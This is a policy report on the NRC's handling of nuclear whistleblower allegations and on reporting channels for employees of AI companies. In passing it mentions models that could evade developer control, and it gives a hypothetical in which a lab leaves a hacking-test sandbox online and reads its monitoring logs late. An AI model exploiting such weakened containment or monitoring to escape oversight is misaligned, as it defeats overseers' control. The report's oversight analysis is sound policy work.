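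The offer of mediation does not extend the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Department of Labor. Ellen's manager moved her 40 days before she called the NRC, so she has until day 140 after the call to file. If the offer reaches her on day 28 and she waits for four months of talks to end before filing, she will miss the deadline. She would be wise to file the complaint first and mediate afterward.

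Mediation could get Ellen her old job back, which the NRC cannot order. On day 100, the company agrees to reinstate her, and she settles. The NRC continues to evaluate the pump and the test records because the settlement covers only the retaliation.

Other workers at the plant benefit less from a settlement. Nobody establishes whether the manager retaliated, and the company pays no penalty. GAO pointed out in 1997 that a company could settle each complaint in turn without changing how its managers behave. The directive only partly addresses this risk. If several workers at a company report fear of retaliation, a history of settlements strengthens the case for the NRC to do more. The Agency Allegation Advisor also helps plan how to deal with licensees that have a significant history of such allegations.

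The NRC can also act before a company retaliates. If a worker reasonably fears retaliation and agrees to be identified to the company, NRC managers can call, write to or meet with the company's senior managers. They say that the agency knows about the worker's fear and will be watching, and they explain what the company would face if it retaliated. Such a warning could have helped Galatis. However, the worker has to give up anonymity, and the warning may not work.

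When several workers are afraid to raise safety concerns, the NRC can survey the workforce, inspect, investigate or send the company a "chilling effect letter." NRC (2026) announced such a letter to Holtec, the firm that had calculated the heat in the Millstone 1 fuel pool, after an inspection found a chilled work environment. The agency cannot issue a notice of violation for a chilled work environment alone, because no regulation prohibits having one.

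### How far the NRC protects a name

Within the NRC, only staff who need Ellen's name to do their work should learn it. The allegation database contains no names, and staff file her case under a number. The manual prohibits them from keeping a separate list that matches numbers with names. Resident inspectors hear about open allegations at their plant, but they learn who made one only if they have to evaluate it themselves. If the company asks whether Ellen is an alleger, the NRC normally neither confirms nor denies it.

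The protection has limits, and the NRC must explain them to every alleger it can reach. In a retaliation investigation, the NRC always names the worker to the employer. In other wrongdoing cases, investigators can decide to reveal the name if the investigation requires it. The head of the responsible office can also approve disclosure on the other grounds in the 2001 draft directive, such as an overriding safety issue or a court order, and when the Freedom of Information Act requires it.

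An alleger who has spoken to the press may count as "widely known," and the NRC can then release the name in response to a public records request. Galatis would have counted as widely known after his petition. When the NRC discloses a name, staff must in most cases notify the alleger in writing, and by phone if possible. They must do the same if they learn that the agency has released a name by mistake. An NRC investigator's "inadvertent" breach of Galatis's confidentiality would require such a notice today.

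A worker who will not speak under these terms may be able to become a confidential source. The NRC normally signs an agreement with the worker, though it can grant the status orally at first. Staff then take extra precautions, such as sending letters in plain envelopes and driving rental cars to meetings. Even when there is an overriding safety issue, staff must get the source's consent or take the question to the commissioners before revealing the name to the company. The NRC also generally needs the source's consent or the commissioners' approval to share the name with other agencies, but it can share it with the Justice Department and other law enforcement partners without either.

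This status is not available for a retaliation complaint, and the NRC does not offer it routinely. Someone willing to give the information without it ordinarily will not get it. This rule limits the number of secrets the agency has to keep, but a frightened worker who cooperates immediately can end up with less protection than one who knows to hold out for an agreement. The NRC can also revoke the status in extreme cases, such as when a source intentionally gives false information. If someone will neither talk nor accept an agreement, the agency may consider a subpoena.

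### Letters, deadlines and closure

Ellen receives an acknowledgment letter on day 28. It restates her concerns, offers mediation, explains the separate route through the Department of Labor and tells her the NRC is considering a request to the company. The letter and the first board meeting have the same 30-day limit, so if the board meets on the last day, staff have almost no time to write the letter.

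| Step | Time the directive allows | In Ellen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Write-up reaches the coordinator | 5 calendar days | Day 3 |
| First board meeting | Normally 30 calendar days | Day 20 |
| Acknowledgment letter | Normally 30 calendar days | Day 28 |
| Further board meetings on an old allegation | At 6 months, then about every 4 months | None required, because only the investigation is still open |
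| Status letters | Every 180 days or sooner | Days 180 and 360 |
| Closure letter | No fixed limit | Day 400 |
| Reply if the alleger objects | Normally 30 days | Only if she writes back |

The limits measure activity more than quality, and several allow for exceptions. During a federal government shutdown, the agency still accepts concerns but its letters may be late, according to a notice on the same NRC page for reporting concerns. In a fact sheet, the NRC promises workers an update if a review takes more than six months, but if the review is an investigation, they may learn little more than that work is continuing.

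The requirement for repeat board meetings has a larger gap. By day 180 the NRC has resolved Ellen's concern about the pump, and only the investigation of the test records is open, so the board does not have to meet again. Managers may still discuss the case at their regular meetings with the investigators. The 1990 guidance made a similar exception, which would have covered much of the Millstone investigation. Boards now meet slightly less often on open technical concerns than that guidance required.

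The NRC closes the allegation once it has dealt with every concern in it. The closure letter must set out the facts, the agency's evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. If staff relied on the company's answer, they must describe what the company did and how the NRC checked it. Staff can also close a concern because they lack enough information to reach a conclusion. Sometimes they confirm a fact but not that it is a problem. If Ellen's pump had delivered less water than expected but still enough for every accident in the safety analysis report, the NRC would have confirmed the low flow in its letter and told her that it had not substantiated an inadequacy.

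The investigators conclude that two technicians falsified the tests, and the NRC plans a penalty. The agency normally has to tell the company before telling Ellen. She then gets her closure letter without waiting for the final penalty.

A guard who reports a security weakness learns less. Staff sort security concerns into three categories by how serious each would be if true. They judge seriousness using the NRC's ratings for inspection findings, where green is the least serious, and for violations, where Severity Level IV is the least serious of four.

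| Category | The concern, if true | What the closure letter contains |
|---|---|---|
| I | A weakness that other sites may share | The concern itself, with no details of the evaluation or conclusion |
| II | A finding more serious than green, or a violation more serious than Level IV | The concern, with limited information about the evaluation and conclusions |
| III | At most a green finding or a Level IV violation | The concern, what staff did and what they concluded, but not how the plant is compensating for the weakness |

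This secrecy is reasonable because an attacker could use a detailed letter. But allegers cannot point out what the NRC missed if they cannot see how it evaluated their concern, and they learn least about the most serious weaknesses. For categories II and III, staff can tell an alleger more in conversation if the person currently works on the plant's security force and normally has access to such information. The manager who wrote about Peach Bottom would not have qualified because he had already left his job.

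Ellen can write back if she thinks the NRC has made a mistake, an opportunity the Peach Bottom manager never had. The board must then meet again to discuss her response with senior managers, and the agency should normally reply within 30 days. But the office that closed the allegation also handles her objection, and the directive gives her no appeal outside that office. She can complain to the Inspector General if she believes NRC staff mishandled her case.

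## What the allegation figures show, 2020 to 2026

Ellen, the engineer in the example, had a better outcome than most real allegers. The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor cases it closed in 2024. By April 2025, it had not substantiated any discrimination concerns from 2024.

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* counts 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023. The allegations concerned reactors, vendors and materials licensees (those that use or process radioactive material outside power reactors). The yearly total stayed between 170 and 270 from 2020 to 2024. It had been falling since 2015 but began to rise again in 2021.

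An allegation usually contains one to three concerns. The number of concerns fell by 12% in 2024, much more than the number of allegations did. One large project can distort the totals. People working on the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia made 38 allegations in 2021 but only four in 2024. The national total was still higher in 2024 than in 2021, so allegations from elsewhere must have increased.

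Not all of these allegations come from whistleblowers. Discrimination was the largest category in 2024, but wrongdoing was larger if falsified records and counterfeit parts are counted as wrongdoing. Licensees' representatives reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns as part of their official duties, often to tell the NRC about an internal investigation.

### What a substantiation rate can show

The 18% substantiation rate for reactors was at the bottom of its five-year range, and the high was 26% in 2023. The rate for materials licensees fell from 56% to 39%. Over the five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns.

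These rates cannot show how well the NRC investigates, because nobody knows how many of the concerns were valid. If the agency substantiates 18 concerns out of 100, it may have found every valid one, or there may have been 36 valid ones and it missed half. The NRC counted the letter about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom as unsubstantiated in August 2007, and that probably would not have changed without the video.

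The rate also depends on what people report. Many materials allegations come from consumers who have seen radioactive products for sale online, and these sales are probably easier to confirm than a manager's motive for transferring an employee. Several workers may report the same problem, so one plant can change the national rate. At River Bend in Louisiana, the NRC substantiated eight of the ten allegations it received in 2023. The 2024 rates may change, since some of that year's concerns were still open.

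A better test would be for outsiders to reinvestigate a random sample of the concerns that the NRC did not substantiate. The agency runs a similar but less thorough check on the 39 states that regulate certain radioactive materials under agreements with it. In 2024 its reviewers read the files on 85 of the 182 allegations that 13 of these states had received and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately.

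Even substantiated allegations rarely lead to formal action. The NRC's site tables list about 130 substantiated allegations received about operating reactors from January 2022 to June 2026. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists only three, at Columbia, Hatch and Quad Cities, that prompted a violation, an inspection finding, an order or a similar response. The NRC also published a longer list under that title in June, apparently by mistake, since its figures match those in *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026), the May table of all substantiated allegations.

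The NRC also fines few companies, whether or not a case began with an allegation. In 2025 it took 71 escalated enforcement actions, which are for more serious violations, and 23 of them involved operating reactors. It proposed no fines against reactor licensees that year, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC considers it a good sign that most of its violation notices carry no fine, because this suggests that licensees find and correct violations themselves. This reasoning is less convincing when a worker went to the NRC because the company had done nothing.

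### Discrimination concerns from complaint to outcome

In 2024, 41% of the discrimination concerns from reactors passed the initial *prima facie* test, up from 39% in 2023. The table applies the agency's percentages to 100 concerns.

| Discrimination concerns from reactors, 2024 | Out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| Did not pass the initial test | 59 |
| Passed the test and were still open in April 2025 | About 30 |
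| Passed the test, then the worker withdrew | About 9 |
| Passed the test and closed for another reason | About 2 |
| Substantiated by April 30, 2025 | 0 |

The percentages come from small numbers and are consistent with a group of 23 concerns that passed the test, six of which had closed, five of them because the worker withdrew.

The zero proves little by itself, because most of the concerns that warranted investigation were still open and an investigation can take up to a year. It is more troubling that in 83% of the closed cases, the worker gave up before the NRC reached a conclusion. This fits the objection in James Lieberman's 1994 review that the law left workers to pursue their own cases.

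The NRC says these workers could choose mediation or an investigation but declined both. The agency did not publish their reasons. Some may have found other jobs or settled privately, while others may not have wanted the NRC to name them to their employer. A short, optional question asking workers why they are withdrawing would help separate these explanations.

In 2024 the NRC offered mediation 18 times, and eight of those offers led to an agreement to mediate. By April 2025 only one case had settled, from an allegation made before 2024, and two others were still open. Historically about half of mediated cases have settled, but eight cases in one year are too few to show that mediation has stopped working. The NRC still believes that mediation repairs a workplace faster than an investigation does.

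### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities

Lieberman's team had recommended that the NRC watch for sudden increases in allegations at individual sites, and the agency now does this every year. It counts allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources, on the theory that a high number may mean workers are afraid to raise concerns inside the company. A site with two reactors gets a closer review if its count is more than three times the median for operating sites. The multiple is lower for sites with one reactor and higher for sites with three.

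The median in 2024 was three allegations, so the threshold for a two-reactor plant was ten. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20, up from four the year before, and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11, up from three.

At Saint Lucie, the allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect, most of them from the operations department. The NRC sent two teams to interview staff in 2024. One, on a routine inspection, interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. It concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the company's employee concerns program. The other, led by a safety culture specialist, interviewed about 75 people in operations. It found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment, in which most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their superiors.

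The routine team's 12 interviews included nobody from the department with the problem. Without the allegations, the NRC might have relied on those interviews and concluded that the plant was healthy.

Inspectors returned in December 2024 to check the company's corrective actions. In March 2025 they interviewed another 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new safety culture issues. The NRC also closed all six discrimination concerns from 2024 without substantiating any. A third of the workers who raised them had decided not to pursue their complaints. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists no Saint Lucie case that passed the initial test, so the agency probably never fully investigated the six concerns.

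The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, said that the NRC had cited no violations and that the company was already correcting the problems, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns*. But the NRC cannot cite a company for a chilled work environment alone. It usually responds with a chilling effect letter, and it sent none in 2024.

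Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the newspaper that the NRC discourages inspectors from escalating their findings, which makes a plant's "green" safety rating less meaningful. The NRC (2025) concluded that Saint Lucie had operated safely throughout 2024. That may be correct, but it does not settle the concern about the plant's operators, because a plant can run well for years while people keep quiet about a developing fault.

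Inspectors reached a different conclusion about the same kind of signal at Quad Cities. In late 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 179 people, including security staff, who had raised more concerns than other departments. They judged the work environment adequate and found that the company had dealt with problems from a 2023 inspection. The only allegation of a chilled environment was anonymous and too vague to evaluate.

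The NRC reached this conclusion before it had resolved many of the individual cases. Its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows nine Quad Cities allegations still open at the end of January 2026, two of them from 2023. The NRC's annual report also gives two conflicting accounts of what happened to the plant's four discrimination concerns from 2024. The general finding may well be right, given how many people the inspectors heard from, but it does not settle whether somebody retaliated against a particular worker.

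Counting allegations can also miss a plant. Sequoyah in Tennessee had eight allegations in 2024, just below the threshold. But five discrimination allegations from that year passed the initial test, more than at any other reactor site. The NRC could add a second trigger based on the number of discrimination allegations that pass this test. Neither trigger would catch a plant where workers are too frightened to contact the NRC.

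### Volumes and open cases to mid-2026

The NRC publishes allegation counts for each site and updates them monthly. The totals below are sums of the site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026), its June update and the January table of discrimination cases.

| Operating reactors | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations from outside the NRC | 194 | 167 | 138 | 69 |
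| Discrimination allegations that passed the initial test, as of January 2026 | 28 | 20 | 9 | Too early to count |

Reactor allegations from outside the NRC fell by 17% in 2025 and continued at the same pace in the first half of 2026. The annual report describes reactor allegations as constant in 2024, possibly because it also counts those raised by NRC staff. The count of nine discrimination cases for 2025 is probably too low, since staff may not have assessed the latest complaints by January.

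The fall could mean that plants have fewer problems, that companies handle them better or that workers are less willing to report them. It also varied between plants. Allegations at Saint Lucie fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025. At Palisades, a Michigan plant whose owner was working to restart it, they rose from three to eight, with another six by June 2026.

The backlog shrank too. The NRC had 102 open allegations about operating reactors at the end of January 2026, nearly 40 of them more than a year old, and 81 at the end of June. Over the same period, the number fell from nine to two at Quad Cities and from six to two at Sequoyah. The agency was therefore still closing cases, though the tables do not show how carefully it handled them.

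### Fewer inspections and a new organization

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reorganize so that it could license reactors faster. It also told the agency to revise reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) says the order requires staff cuts but allows licensing teams to grow. It lists reforming the agency "while ensuring regulatory integrity" among those challenges, but does not say that anything had gone wrong.

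Michael King, the NRC's executive director, argued for fewer inspections in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). A 38% cut would reduce baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. King noted that events with the potential to lead to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Since 2020, reactors have had roughly half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the program's first five years. Since 2015, inspectors have made about 70% fewer findings above the lowest level of significance than before, though King acknowledged that a change in the security thresholds explains some of this drop.

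This is good evidence that the plants run more reliably than they did in 2000. It is weaker evidence that they will stay reliable with less inspection, because they improved under the fuller program. It also does not measure whether workers feel able to report problems.

The change most relevant to allegations is to the inspection of how companies find and fix problems, during which inspectors also routinely ask workers whether they feel free to speak up. King's staff proposed to end it as a separate team inspection. Commissioner Matthew Marzano objected in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) that this could make it harder to detect "early signs of declining safety culture." The commissioners kept the team inspection but weakened it. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording their decision, the team will visit every three years instead of every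 two, have two fewer inspectors, and examine only the company's corrective action program.

It is unclear how much inspectors will still ask about fear of retaliation. The NRC's slides on the change make reviews of obstacles to the free flow of information an optional sample. But the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure in force since September 1, still lists as an objective confirming that workers can raise safety concerns. It budgets 64 to 81 hours for each team visit. Interviewing 179 people, the number heard at Quad Cities, for 20 minutes each would take about 60 hours, so a team would have to rely on focus groups or hear from far fewer people. The NRC can still order a special assessment like the one at Saint Lucie, but it needs a reason to do so, which may have to come from allegers.

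Marzano also noted that engineering inspections have been moving away from deep reviews of old licensing and design basis issues. George Galatis's fuel pool problem was this kind of issue. Inspectors today are less likely to find a similar mismatch without an engineer's report.

Under another 2026 change, a finding of low to moderate significance no longer counts toward a plant's performance category if the licensee identified it, according to Morgan Lewis. The NRC wants to encourage companies to look for faults, but a similar policy gave Northeast credit for Galatis's discovery in 1994. The NRC should ask who found the problem, and how the company treated that person, before it gives credit.

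The reorganization changes who directs the people handling allegations. The NRC (2026) argued in February that combining licensing and inspection in each area of its work would create a single point of accountability and make regional offices more consistent. Morgan Lewis saw the end of the separate enforcement office as part of a shift toward licensing. Camacho's *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (2026), an E&E News article that drew on anonymous interviews with three agency employees, reported that staff saw the plan more as a bureaucratic and political move than as a change to their daily work. Even if investigators' daily work stays the same, the risk to their independence remains.

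### Effects on allegation work so far

The documented effects are mostly organizational. The NRC has changed its inspection procedures and moved the allegation, enforcement and investigation staff. None of the published figures shows that it now handles allegations worse or more slowly. Outsiders' allegations about reactors were already falling in 2024, before the executive order, so the order cannot explain the whole decline. The monthly figures stop in June 2026, before the new problem-resolution procedure took effect and around when the NRC planned to complete its reorganization.

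Everything else is a prediction. The NRC expects closer cooperation between inspectors and enforcement staff. Marzano worries that resident inspectors will be overextended because they are taking on parts of the engineering, security and emergency preparedness inspections that specialists used to do. The commissioners ordered extra training in response. Resident inspectors will also spend fewer hours on their own routine inspections, so they could have more or less time for allegations.

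The drop in specialists' visits is a clearer concern. Ellen's review board used a routine visit to check her pump discreetly. The main engineering inspection is now less frequent, so boards will have fewer such visits to use. A board may then have to send a special inspector, which could draw attention to the alleger, or ask the licensee for information.

The commissioners told the staff to review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and to assess the combined effect of all the regulatory changes. They also allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. In their memo, they did not ask for a comparison of allegations before and after the changes, though the NRC already publishes most of the figures needed for one. Future changes to the oversight program will normally not require a vote by the commissioners, but the staff will inform them, sometimes in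 notes that the public may not see.

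## Where employees of AI companies can report a danger in 2026

No agency oversees AI companies the way the NRC oversees nuclear power plants, and the United States has no federal AI regulator with resident inspectors and an allegations board. The European Commission opened a reporting channel in November 2025, and a California law took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a federal bill was still pending in October 2026.

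Suppose a safety engineer named Victor works in San Francisco for a large AI company. The company promised in its published safety framework to run certain tests before releasing a model, and Victor finds that his team skipped one. He also believes the model could help a criminal shut down hospital networks. His first concern resembles George Galatis's, because the company is not doing what its own safety document describes. His second concern may not involve a broken rule.

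### The European Commission's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office's whistleblower channel is open to people with a professional connection to such a provider, or to a provider of certain other systems the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the other two channels, one for members of the public and one for companies that build products on another company's model.

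An employee whose company offers its model in the EU could use the European Commission's reporting tool to report a harmful practice or another violation of the AI Act. The employee could attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions and send updates on the report through a secure inbox without learning the employee's name. The NRC had no such inbox when the former security manager at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant asked it not to contact him. The Commission also promises confidentiality, but its page on the tool gives no deadline for a reply and no figures on reports received.

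The EU launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act eight months before users were due to gain legal protection against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the EU's Whistleblower Directive would begin to cover them. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed the tool's encryption. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably help an engineer in Paris more than it would help Victor.

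The AI Office has stronger powers than the American offices an employee might report to. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine the provider. It does not station inspectors at the companies.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers,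 and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, as companies have trained larger models.

Victor can report the skipped test whatever his job is. California already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear licensee has less freedom, because some departures from its safety analysis report require a license amendment.

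The hospital concern is harder to report because it may not involve a violation. For such dangers, SB 53 protects only "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. It thinks a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

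The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
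- evade the control of its developer or user.

Victor is a covered employee, but his concern fails this test because a human criminal would direct the attack. SB 53 would not protect him for reporting it, no matter how many patients might die. The NRC's definition of an allegation has no such threshold.

#### Which office receives which report

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, but its staff refer calls to other agencies for review and possible investigation. If a danger breaks no law, it is unclear which agency would receive the referral. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction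 over these risks.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports mainly from companies. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to it within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

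The office must review incident reports from developers, but under the law it only "may review" reports from the public. Officials could therefore set aside a report that Victor filed through the public channel, though they would have to review one from his employer about the same event. This is a poor way to learn about incidents that a company has left out or described badly, as Northeast did in its 1993 event report on the fuel pool.

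SB 53 makes the company, not the state, responsible for keeping the employee informed. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Galatis would have benefited from the monthly updates. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could probably identify who sent a report, especially if few employees are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not forbid the company from trying.

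SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to assess an employee's report and does not require a reply. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, but both state offices may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, a list that does not include the employee's identity. An older statute requires the hotline to keep a caller's name confidential, but only during the initial review.

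#### Retaliation and penalties

Victor would have good legal tools if his company fired him for reporting the skipped test. SB 53 gives him the same worker-friendly burden of proof that Section 211 gives nuclear workers. A California court can order temporary relief while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether his treatment would scare his colleagues out of reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal.

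The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A large developer that breaks its safety framework or fails to report an incident can owe up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty. The state could obtain documents through a lawsuit, but SB 53 gives neither state office the power to inspect a developer.

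California has not yet had to produce any figures. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized information about employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incident reports. The annual reports have to cover only the reports that officials have reviewed, so they can leave out any that nobody looked at.

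### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will write rules, enforce the act and receive developers' reports of safety incidents. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General can also enforce some of large developers' obligations.

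The act's effect on workers is less certain. The original bill would have barred companies from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review described a ban on retaliation against employees who tell the developer or the Attorney General about a substantial risk of critical harm. That description predates the March amendments, so a worker should check the amended text before relying on this protection.

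New York's general whistleblower law may matter more. It covers contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also protects reports of a significant danger to even one person, so a colleague of Victor's in New York would probably have more protection than he does if they reported the hospital risk.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill's passage in October 2026.

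The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report inside the company, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, to the Attorney General or to Congress. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill and list its remedies as reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. A worker would generally have six years to seek these remedies, compared with 180 days for a nuclear worker. The company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to stop a protected report.

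The bill would treat Victor's two concerns differently than SB 53 does. The skipped test breaks a California law, and the only legal violations the bill covers are those of federal law. The hospital risk could qualify as a danger to public safety, because the bill has no threshold of 50 deaths.

But the bill has another condition, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove. A report of a danger would qualify only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any step it had taken. Northeast, for example, could have pointed to the consultants and task forces it used to answer Galatis.

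If Congress passes the bill, the Department of Labor would handle AI workers' retaliation complaints, much as it does for nuclear workers under Section 211. But the bill would not create an equivalent of the NRC to receive reports of a danger, or require anyone to check whether the danger was real.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The companies' commitments are voluntary, though the accord calls them "morally binding."

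Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

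None of the four layers gives an employee a route to government. An employee could tell the internal team or the auditor about a problem, but both report to the company's own board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At Millstone, by contrast, the outside overseers reported to the NRC as well as to the company.

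In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee review by then. They did not set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

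Auditors' staff may be poorly protected if they find something alarming. SB 53 does not cover employees of outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues argue that the federal bill would also leave out many of these employees, because they work for the testing organization and not for the AI company they would be reporting. They propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. That change would matter more once six large companies have hired auditors.

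### The channels beside the NRC

The table leaves out the accord because it does not give employees a channel to an official body.

| | NRC | EU AI Office | California | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Formal procedures since 1982 | Tool open since November 2025; legal protection due from August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Not passed as of October 2026 |
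| Who may report | Anyone | People professionally connected to a provider | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only covered employees | Developers; workers' position under the amended act uncertain | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| About what | Any impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | Safety incidents | Violations of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers |
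| Who reads it | Allegation Review Board | AI Office staff | Attorney General's hotline, which refers calls elsewhere; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No dedicated office |
| Deadline, duty to assess, feedback | Board normally meets within 30 days; status letters; written conclusions | Progress updates by secure inbox; no published deadline | No deadline or reply from the state; review required only for developers' incident reports; monthly updates from large developers | Not set for workers' reports | None |
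| Can it demand documents or inspect? | Yes, both | Can demand documents and evaluate models | No inspection power in SB 53; Attorney General can sue | Can make rules and enforce them | No new powers |
| Published figures | Yearly report, monthly counts for each site | None on the tool's page | First reports due from January 1, 2027 | None yet | None |

A US senator responded to AI insiders before any of these channels existed. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the agreements the following month. But the complaint concerned employment contracts, and a senator's letter is much weaker than an investigation. There is no public example of an agency confirming an insider's report of a dangerous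 model and making the company fix it. Confidentiality rules could hide such a case, and California's first annual reports will give only anonymized totals.

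## Designing an intake process for an AI regulator from the Millstone record

Suppose an engineer named Nadia builds test environments at a large AI company. According to the company's published safety framework, staff test a model's hacking ability in an environment with no internet connection, and someone outside the test team reads the activity logs within a day. For 14 months, her team has left an internet connection open so that the model can download software, and reviewers often read the logs a week late. Nadia has complained twice, but her managers say both practices are harmless because no model has ever escaped.

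Suppose also that Congress has created a federal AI regulator that can demand documents, inspect companies and order them to pause a test. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, as California already requires. Nadia's report then resembles George Galatis's, because in both cases a routine practice no longer matches the document that describes it and managers are relying on a clean record.

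### Intake and the central log

Nadia writes to the agency through a secure website without giving her name. The agency gives her a code phrase so she can later prove she is the same person, a method the NRC's allegations directive suggests for anonymous callers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) also recommends letting people report anonymously, online or through a lawyer.

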